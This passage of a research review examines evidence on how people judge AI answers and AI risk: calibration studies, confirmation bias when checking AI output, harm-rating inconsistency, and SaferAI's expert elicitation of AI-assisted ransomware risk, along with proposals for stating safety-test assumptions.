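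Cau and Spano built on the feedback method in two studies. Participants predicted people's incomes by choosing between two possible answers for each prediction, so they were judging the correctness of an answer. In the first study, 128 people made 20 predictions without AI. They learned whether each answer was right and whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. By the researchers' cut-off, about 116 were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident.

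In the second study, 159 people went through the same exercise and then made another 20 predictions. One group had no AI help. A second group answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise. A third group got help tailored to how well calibrated they had been.

Both groups with AI help were more accurate than the group without it. Only the group that answered before seeing the AI's suggestion had confidence that matched its accuracy better than the group without AI. The group without AI did not improve in accuracy or calibration from the first 20 predictions to the next 20, so learning that they were overconfident was not enough to help people improve on either measure.

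The results on reliance cast doubt on the gains in the other groups. Cau and Spano attribute those gains to people agreeing too readily with the AI and adopting its confidence, not to careful assessment of its advice. This can produce a good calibration score without self-knowledge. If an AI model states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, someone who copies its answers and its confidence has a calibration error of zero. If the next model also states 80% but is right only 60% of the time, copying it makes that person overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers who measure evaluators' calibration should therefore record whether the evaluators had help from an AI model.

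Everyone in the second study received feedback, so there was no randomised control group. Each person's calibration error was also noisy because it was calculated from only 20 answers. Ma and colleagues' result may be more positive because feedback helps people while they are receiving it, but the benefit wears off afterwards.

Cau and Spano also measured two personality traits. People who enjoy demanding thought rated their own performance more highly but were no more accurate. Those more willing to weigh evidence against their beliefs were more accurate in the second set of predictions. If the same holds for evaluators, being willing to change an answer may be more useful than enjoying reflection.

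### Explanations and confidence

Evaluators sometimes read an AI model's own explanation of why an answer is right. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the system. They could change their answer and confidence each time.

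| Stage | Right answers | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they then saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The rise in confidence was small, and some of it could have come from seeing the same puzzle a third time, because everyone went through the stages in the same order. Still, the pattern matches the third hypothesis about the self-scrutiny form, that it would raise confidence without improving judgements.

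Explanations had a very different effect when the same researchers used logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They randomly assigned each of 80 people to one of four kinds of AI help. Everyone answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Right answers overall |
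|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped people accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. With the explanations, people were more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

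One plausible reason for the difference is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question, while a fluent description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. The two experiments also used different AI systems, so the difference in tasks may not be the only cause. In both experiments, people judged whether an answer was correct, but an evaluator who reads a model's explanation of its own misbehaviour often has nothing comparable to check it against.

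AI advice can also make people more confident in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 300 participants to receive AI advice or none. Those who received advice became more confident in the AI and in their own planning.

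The researchers removed an important step from each piece of advice. Participants who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often missed that step. Participants chose how much to rely on the advice, so careless planners may have used it more. They were judging their own plans, but the problem could also affect risk assessment. If an AI model drafts a list of assumptions for an evaluator, the evaluator may check each one without noticing that another is missing.

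### Knowledge of AI and self-assessment

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, found a weak tendency for people who knew more about AI to judge their own performance with it less accurately. In their first study, 246 people answered 20 LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT, then estimated how many they had got right. On average, they estimated 16.5 but got 13.0 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

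People who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, but the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in their errors. Claimed technical understanding had almost no relation to actual scores (−0.06). Two other kinds of AI knowledge, judging AI critically and using it in practice, had no significant link to overestimation. People rated their own knowledge in a questionnaire, so the correlation might partly reflect some people rating themselves highly on everything.

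Participants were also almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, with average ratings of 77 and 82 on a scale from 0 to 100. More than half described an approach that the researchers classed as high trust in the AI, such as pasting in the questions and accepting the replies.

In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues tested whether a bonus for accuracy would help participants estimate their own scores. The 245 people who used ChatGPT still overestimated their scores by 3.8 points on average. The 207 who worked without AI overestimated theirs by 3.9 points, so using AI was not the only cause of the error, and perhaps not the main one.

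These people were judging their own test results, and most were not AI specialists. Even so, readers should not take "works closely with AI" in a background statement as evidence that someone assesses themselves accurately. METR had a similar worry about how Anthropic's technical staff estimated their own productivity.

### Looking for errors and finding none

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether looking for evidence against a verdict helps people who check an AI model's answers. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and updated their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate.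 Half of them also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants had been told that the AI was usually but not always correct. Participants without the research questions got 74% right, and participants with them got 73%. They had each spent about 16 hours on research and would have done slightly better by accepting every AI answer.

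Participants' confidence in the AI rose again after the research, even when its answer was wrong. They moved towards wrong answers less than towards right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One explained that nothing they had read "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the answer must be right.

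Finding no contradiction justifies some extra confidence, but not much if the search was unlikely to find one. Suppose that research turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, for 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident should rise to 78% after finding nothing and fall to 43% after finding a contradiction. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to 71%, but in the experiment it rose.

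Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. This is reasonable, but their experiment cannot fully establish it because everyone saw the AI's answer before starting their research. A group that researched the questions without seeing an answer would have shown how much the AI's answer influenced the others. The experiment also included only 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and some online sources may have misled people in the same direction as the AI.

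The research questions may have failed because they were not good enough. For the 12 wrong answers, specialists thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A self-scrutiny form could have the same weakness if its questions cover everything except the assumption that is wrong.

Participants recorded a first judgement before seeing the AI's answer, much as a fingerprint examiner records a mark before seeing the suspect's print, but this did not prevent the problem either. They knew little about the subjects, so they had little reason to prefer their first estimates to the AI's answer. The method may work better for evaluators who can form a well-founded opinion.

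In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried something closer to considering the opposite. They had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older model, and showed half of them arguments for both possible answers. Those who saw the arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. Considering the opposite is supposed to work by making people search their own memories for contrary evidence, which these participants did not have to do because the model had written the arguments.

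In both experiments, participants judged whether an answer was correct. An evaluator who reads a developer's verdict of "low risk" and looks for problems in the test results has a similar but harder task, because nobody can later check the verdict against an answer key. Newer AI models make fewer mistakes on questions like these. This makes trusting them a better policy on average, but it may also make people less likely to notice the remaining errors.

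### Harm ratings and wording

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed ratings in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of various requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. The raters did not judge the model's replies or its overall risk. The researchers found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, and compared the scores that the same person gave to both requests in a pair.

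In 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, the scores differed by no more than 15 points, but in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. One person scored a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and the same request in different technical wording at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences to wording. Some may be ordinary noise, because people also rate inconsistently when the wording stays the same. In another dataset they examined, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. To measure the effect of wording alone, the researchers would have needed to compare these differences with how much ratings vary when people rate the same request, in the same words, at two different times. Three pairs of requests are also too few to show how common the effect is.

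Inconsistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. No correct harm scores exist, so this does not show that the new verdicts were better. The link between inconsistency and lower scores could be partly an effect of the scale, because someone who gives nearly every request 100 will look very consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary.

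In the same analysis, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between people. This is a reason to doubt how much background statements can reveal, since reading one from every rater would hardly have helped anyone predict whose scores would change with the wording. Giving each rater a few disguised repeat questions would have been more informative. An organisation could test its own evaluators this way by describing the same incident to them in two different ways.

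### Using past incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) comes closest to studying judgements of AI risk. Participants assessed the risks of an AI product using a tool that finds similar cases of past harm. This is a wider question than whether one answer is correct, but they were judging a product built on an AI model, not the model itself.

The tool draws on 2,034 recorded incidents and descriptions of 10,443 products. A language model describes each incident and product by eight features, such as the type of technology, the intended users and the setting. The tool then scores how relevant each incident is to the new product, based on the features they share and how similar their descriptions are. It shows the user the five highest-scoring incidents, with an imagined scenario of how something similar could happen to the new product. It also suggests ratings for likelihood, harmfulness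 and urgency, which the user can change.

Tang and colleagues studied 21 people familiar with AI. From the participants' diagrams and spoken accounts, the researchers concluded that the participants considered more kinds of risk, used incidents more often to justify their views, and worked in a more structured way. The participants also noticed that the tool had left out important factors, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, so the researchers added 13 features.

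These are improvements in how people reason, but they don't show that the resulting risk estimates were more accurate. The British analysts who used ACH also became more thorough without becoming more accurate. Tang and colleagues used a language model to compare the incidents recommended by their tool with those recommended by a simpler one. Their tool won 86.2% of the comparisons, and 91.4% after they added the new features, but the comparisons didn't test people's risk judgements.

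Past incidents could correct a serious weakness of self-scrutiny by giving evaluators outside information. However, a list of similar failures does not show how often similar products fail. The tool's incidents and products come from separate sources, so dividing its 2,034 incidents by its 10,443 products would not give a failure rate. An evaluator who sees five failures and a vivid scenario for a sixth may overestimate the risk, and the tool's suggested ratings could anchor the evaluator's own. Also showing comparable products that caused no known harm would help, but these would be harder to find because people rarely report the absence of harm.

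### The missing trial

Researchers appear not to have published any trial that randomly assigned people to examine their own assumptions, background or confidence, asked them to judge AI risks, and scored those judgements against what later happened. Arzberger and colleagues studied self-examination but had no correct answers to compare people's judgements with. Cau and Spano had correct answers and included a form of self-examination, but they asked about incomes. Tang and colleagues asked about the risks of AI products, but gave people past cases to consider instead of questions about themselves.

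Researchers who ran the trial outlined earlier could ask for a probability at every stage, as Recchia and colleagues did, to see when confidence rises and whether accuracy rises with it. Participants would have to work without AI help, or with the same help in every group, so that nobody could improve their calibration just by copying a model.

A trial could collect enough judgements. Recchia and colleagues collected about 5,000 final probabilities, more than the 2,600 to 3,900 judgements in the earlier estimate for such a trial, although from fewer people than in that estimate. Including enough different questions would be harder. Those probabilities covered only 48 questions, and measuring directional bias to within 5 points would take nearly 400. The freelancers in that study were also available for 16 hours of research each, but specialists who assess AI models may not be.

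## Case reports from AI risk assessment

Without a trial, the nearest evidence comes from organisations that build some self-scrutiny into their assessments of AI risk. The most detailed account is from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) describes how nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI could help a ransomware gang. The experts wrote down their reasons, stated how confident they were, heard objections and estimated again. These steps cover much of the five-step form, but not the background statement.

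### Delphi, IDEA and the four-step question

SaferAI adapted its procedure from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a question separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop the most senior or most talkative person from deciding the result.

The IDEA protocol is a version of Delphi in which the experts also talk to one another. Its name stands for its four stages:

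1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts compare their estimates and reasons.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second estimates.

For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Here the experts choose the range first and then judge their confidence in it, whereas researchers usually fix the confidence in advance, for example by asking for a 90% interval.

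The analyst can then convert the ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, and they are 60% confident that the true value lies between 10 and 30%. A simple way to convert this to an 80% confidence range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of about 7 to 33%.

Some evidence for these methods comes from other fields. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010) that experts were less overconfident with the four-step question than with a version that fixed the confidence level. Gene Rowe and George Wright's review of earlier experiments, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in two.

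Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the whole IDEA protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). Seventy-six people forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers scored the answers once the outcomes were known. Judgements improved after discussion, and pooled answers almost always beat individual ones. But everyone used the protocol, so the study cannot show how much people would have improved just by estimating twice. Pooling also helps whether or not people have examined their own reasoning.

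### One ransomware scenario

The SaferAI team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine considered a scenario in which a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies and encrypts the company's data, and demands a ransom.

The experts estimated ten quantities: how many such gangs there are, how often each attacks, the chance of success at six stages of an attack, the ransom, and the victim's recovery costs. They received a baseline for each, meaning its value if AI gave attackers no real help.

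They then estimated how AI would change each quantity at five levels of ability, each corresponding to a task from one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. A typical question was how likely the gang would be to get through a particular stage if it had an AI that could reliably solve the task for a given level and all the easier ones.

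Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels, with four numbers per estimate, in each of two rounds. This came to about 400 numbers, plus written reasons. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate that one such scenario takes up to a month of part-time work. They also describe the help that experts receive, including advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises. During the discussion, superforecasters question the experts' reasons.

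The discussion exposed assumptions linking a benchmark score to real harm. Some experts argued that technical skill was not the main obstacle to entering the ransomware business, because established groups decide whom to admit. One group, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone using old, publicly available ransomware code. Some countered that victims take a threat more seriously when they know the group's name.

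The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. In earlier models, most abilities improved together, so a model that programmed well usually negotiated well too. Some experts thought this was less true of newer models, whose developers train them more heavily on technical tasks. An expert working alone might not have questioned the assumption that all abilities improve together.

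This exchange of knowledge is an advantage over the five-step form, which evaluators fill in alone, but it also makes the effect of self-scrutiny harder to isolate. Murray and colleagues summarise the arguments but do not show which ones changed anyone's estimate. Even if they did, an expert's second estimate could have been better because of their own reflection, a colleague's facts, or moving towards the group's view.

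### Confidence and disagreement

The researchers checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. A high correlation means the expert gave wider ranges when further from the others. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

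Murray and colleagues call this measure coherence to consensus and suggest that experts with low values may be consistently overconfident or underconfident. They acknowledge that it does not measure accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. An expert who gives a narrow range because they have good private reasons to disagree will score badly even if they are right. Someone who gave a narrow range and shared the forecasting panel's error about the laboratory trial would have scored well.

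The units may also affect the result, because the calculation uses the raw width of each range and the raw distance from the average. If it combines dollars with probabilities, the dollar estimates will have both large widths and large distances, which would produce a correlation even for an expert who never considered the group's opinion.

Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. However, probabilities cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far apart estimates of them can be. Disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The disagreement probably reflects real uncertainty about AI systems that did not yet exist.

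In one case, an expert gave an estimate about a third as high as the baseline, as though AI would make the attackers less effective. The researchers think the expert ignored the baseline, but the expert may have disagreed with it instead. Suppose the baseline is 200 gangs, but an expert believes there are only 50 and that AI would double that number. The expert would answer 100, which, compared with the baseline, would wrongly suggest that they expect AI to halve the number of gangs.

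Another expert gave the same estimate for a quantity at all five levels of AI ability. This could have been carelessness, or a considered view that some other obstacle mattered more. Either way, software could flag the repeated estimate and prompt the expert to explain it. That would probably catch such slips more reliably than a general request to reflect, and it would take almost no effort.

### Estimates without answers

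Nobody could measure the experts' accuracy, because the questions were about hypothetical AI systems and no data link benchmark scores to the success of real attacks. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims often conceal attacks or never notice them. Even good crime statistics would be hard to interpret, since AI models, attackers and defences all change at once. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

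Murray and colleagues report no scores from the calibration exercises, though the exercises could have supplied some. Without such scores, the analysts weighted all nine experts equally, whereas Cooke's model would have weighted them by their performance on questions with known answers.

The researchers ran one small test with known answers. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 baseline probabilities to review, after secretly replacing three of them and their explanations with false ones. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging because Murray and colleagues worry that reviewers who receive a finished model will anchor on its numbers.

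The result is more impressive if the reviewer rejected few of the nine genuine estimates. Someone who picked three of the 12 at random would find all the false ones once in 220 attempts, and someone who picked six would do so about 9% of the time. The result is less impressive if the errors were obvious. With a single reviewer, the test shows only that an expert can notice false assumptions in someone else's work, not that the same expert would notice their own.

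The team also compared the experts with a language model that played five cybersecurity specialists, each with a written professional background. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The experts therefore predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, so the agreement on probabilities doesn't show that either group was accurate.

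The model sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which is incoherent because the more capable system was supposed to be able to do everything the weaker one could. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily, but the researchers suspect this was partly because the experts had seen all the tasks together.

A few predictions may eventually be testable. In one of SaferAI's ransomware scenarios, each gang carries out many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. They also want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. Such predictions could show whether discussion had improved the experts' estimates, if the researchers kept and scored the estimates made before and after it.

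### Too few experts

In their September 2026 paper on the workshop, Jackson and colleagues describe the lack of suitable people as another obstacle. Useful estimates require someone who understands both AI and the relevant field, such as virology or computer security, and few people do. Participants considered using good general forecasters instead, but some doubted that the forecasters' skill would extend to highly technical questions.

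About one in five of the experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part. At that rate, recruiting the 130 to 200 evaluators needed for the trial outlined earlier would take 620 to 960 invitations. Those who accept may also differ from those who refuse, for example by being more worried about AI or more comfortable with numerical estimates.

According to Jackson and colleagues, researchers rely on expert judgement partly because current tests of AI models do not measure what is needed to estimate risk. Better tests could therefore improve accuracy more than better ways of questioning experts.

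The workshop paper is not fully independent of the SaferAI work, because its authors include Malcolm Murray, the lead author of both SaferAI papers, and three of his SaferAI colleagues. The three papers therefore do not represent three separate groups reaching the same conclusion. This overlap does not make the workshop paper's account of the problems wrong, and its authors are frank about the limits of their own methods. Readers can see the overlap from the author list alone, without a statement about how the authors' backgrounds may have influenced them.

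### Recalibrating assessors

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, proposes a broader procedure, adapted from a method engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Assessors trace the chain of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the likelihood and severity of each step. For every chain, they must record their main assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, known uncertainties and potential biases. They must also say how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong.

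In this demanding form of assumption check, assessors work through a structured list of an AI system's abilities, specialist knowledge, access to tools and other systems, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. The list helps them check assumptions they might not think of themselves. In the medical trials, a list of possible diagnoses helped students more than a general warning about bias, so a list of specific hazards may also work better than an instruction to look for blind spots, though nobody has yet compared the two for AI risk.

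When assessors disagree, they go through a Delphi-based recalibration process intended to "reduce extreme variance". The word "recalibration" is misleading because the assessors compare their estimates with one another's, not with outcomes.

Bringing estimates closer together reduces noise but can increase error. Suppose the true likelihood is 20%, four assessors say 3% and one says 20%. Their average is 6.4%. If the fifth assessor gives in, the team agrees on 3%, which is further from the truth. If the fifth assessor explains an overlooked danger and persuades the others, the same procedure moves all four to the correct estimate. The record should therefore include the original estimates and the reasons for each change, so a later reader can tell whether assessors were persuaded or pressured.

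Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood to avoid false precision. This is sensible when evidence is scarce, but the bands can hide the effects of self-scrutiny. If one band covers 1 to 10% and the next 10 to 100%, the security engineer's revision from 40% to 16% would not change the band, although a revision from 11% to 9% would. Researchers would also need the underlying probabilities to measure the effect of recalibration.

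### Publishing the assumptions behind a test

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their safety tests. Developers assume, for example, that they have thought of all the important ways the model could cause harm, and that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real dangerous activity. They also assume that testers have brought out everything the model can do, although a better prompt or more attempts might have revealed more.

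Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions. They want regulation to stop development if the tests show unacceptable danger or if the assumptions are inadequately justified. By contrast, an evaluator who fills in the five-step form can admit that a crucial assumption has no support and still give a verdict of "low risk".

The higher stakes could also make the statements less honest. If a weak assumption would force a developer to halt a project, the developer has an incentive to leave the assumption out or to describe it in terms that are easy to defend. The proposal therefore depends on a regulator or someone else with enough knowledge to notice what is missing.

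Publishing the assumptions behind a verdict could improve it because the author notices a weak point while writing, because a reader objects to something the author believes, or because the author thinks more carefully when expecting objections. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) supports the last possibility, but only under certain conditions. People tend to think more self-critically when they expect to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, but they tend to move towards the audience's views when they do know them. An evaluator who writes for managers hoping to release a model, or for critics hoping to stop it, knows what the audience wants and is therefore more likely to move towards that view.

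The case reports contain more evidence that objections from readers help than that private reflection does. SaferAI's reviewer found errors that others had planted. Anthropic's account of its protein-design experiment with Opus 5 gave thezvi enough detail to dispute a conclusion that the company's own evaluators had presumably already considered. However, objections are much more likely than private corrections to appear in published documents. If an evaluator removes a bad assumption from a draft, nobody outside the organisation will know.

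A trial could separate these effects by having some evaluators list their assumptions privately, others list them for publication, and a comparison group list none. Researchers would score the estimates before and after outside readers commented. If private listing improved the estimates, the improvement would be due to reflection. If the estimates improved only after the comments, organisations should focus on finding good critics and giving them enough information.

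Assumptions also go out of date. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a running record of each assumption, the evidence for it and how confident the assessors are. A new attack or a much more capable model would prompt a review. After o3 matched the team of virologists, for example, anyone keeping such a record could have found the biosecurity estimates that assumed this was still years away.

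### Rules on independence

Some rules already require part of this. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to explain why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, which is close to an assumption check. But requiring an explanation does not ensure that it is good. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that specialists disagree about what it is.

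Other rules concern the evaluator's relationship to the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Participants in the workshop wanted a stricter rule that would bar an organisation from auditing a developer after providing services to it. The security engineer's employer, which sells tests to the developer, would have to choose between selling those tests and auditing the developer.

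Rules like these do not rely on evaluators knowing their own biases. An outsider can find out who paid for a test, but nobody can check an evaluator's claim to have set loyalty aside. Separation also removes the conflict of interest, which avoids the risk that disclosing it makes advisers exaggerate. But separation cannot remove biases that come from professional training or prior views, so a financially independent virologist may still overestimate what novices can do in a laboratory.

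Independent assessors may also know less about a developer's models than people who have worked with the developer, and specialists are already scarce. Organisations could ask insiders to supply the technical facts and outsiders to make the final judgement, but the outsiders would then depend on the insiders to tell them which facts matter.

### Usable tools and effective tools

Developers of these procedures have mostly shown that people can carry them out. The same is true of responsible-AI tools more broadly, such as checklists, guides and documentation templates that help AI developers identify ethical problems. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications about testing such tools. Most of the tests examined usability, and few examined whether a tool changed how people developed AI.

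Usability matters because evaluators will not complete a form they cannot understand. But a form can be clear, quick and popular without changing any verdicts. Satisfaction ratings could even favour a less effective form, because people may prefer one that confirms their first opinion and spares them extra work and possibly an awkward conversation with a manager.

SaferAI's study goes further than a usability test because it recorded numerical estimates and the reasons for them. An organisation that evaluates AI models could build on this with little extra work by adding a few questions whose answers will be known within months and keeping the estimates from both rounds. It could also plant false assumptions in the material, as SaferAI did, and count how many the evaluators find in their colleagues' work and in drafts they have already approved. The difference between the two counts would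 show how much an evaluator misses without a second reader.
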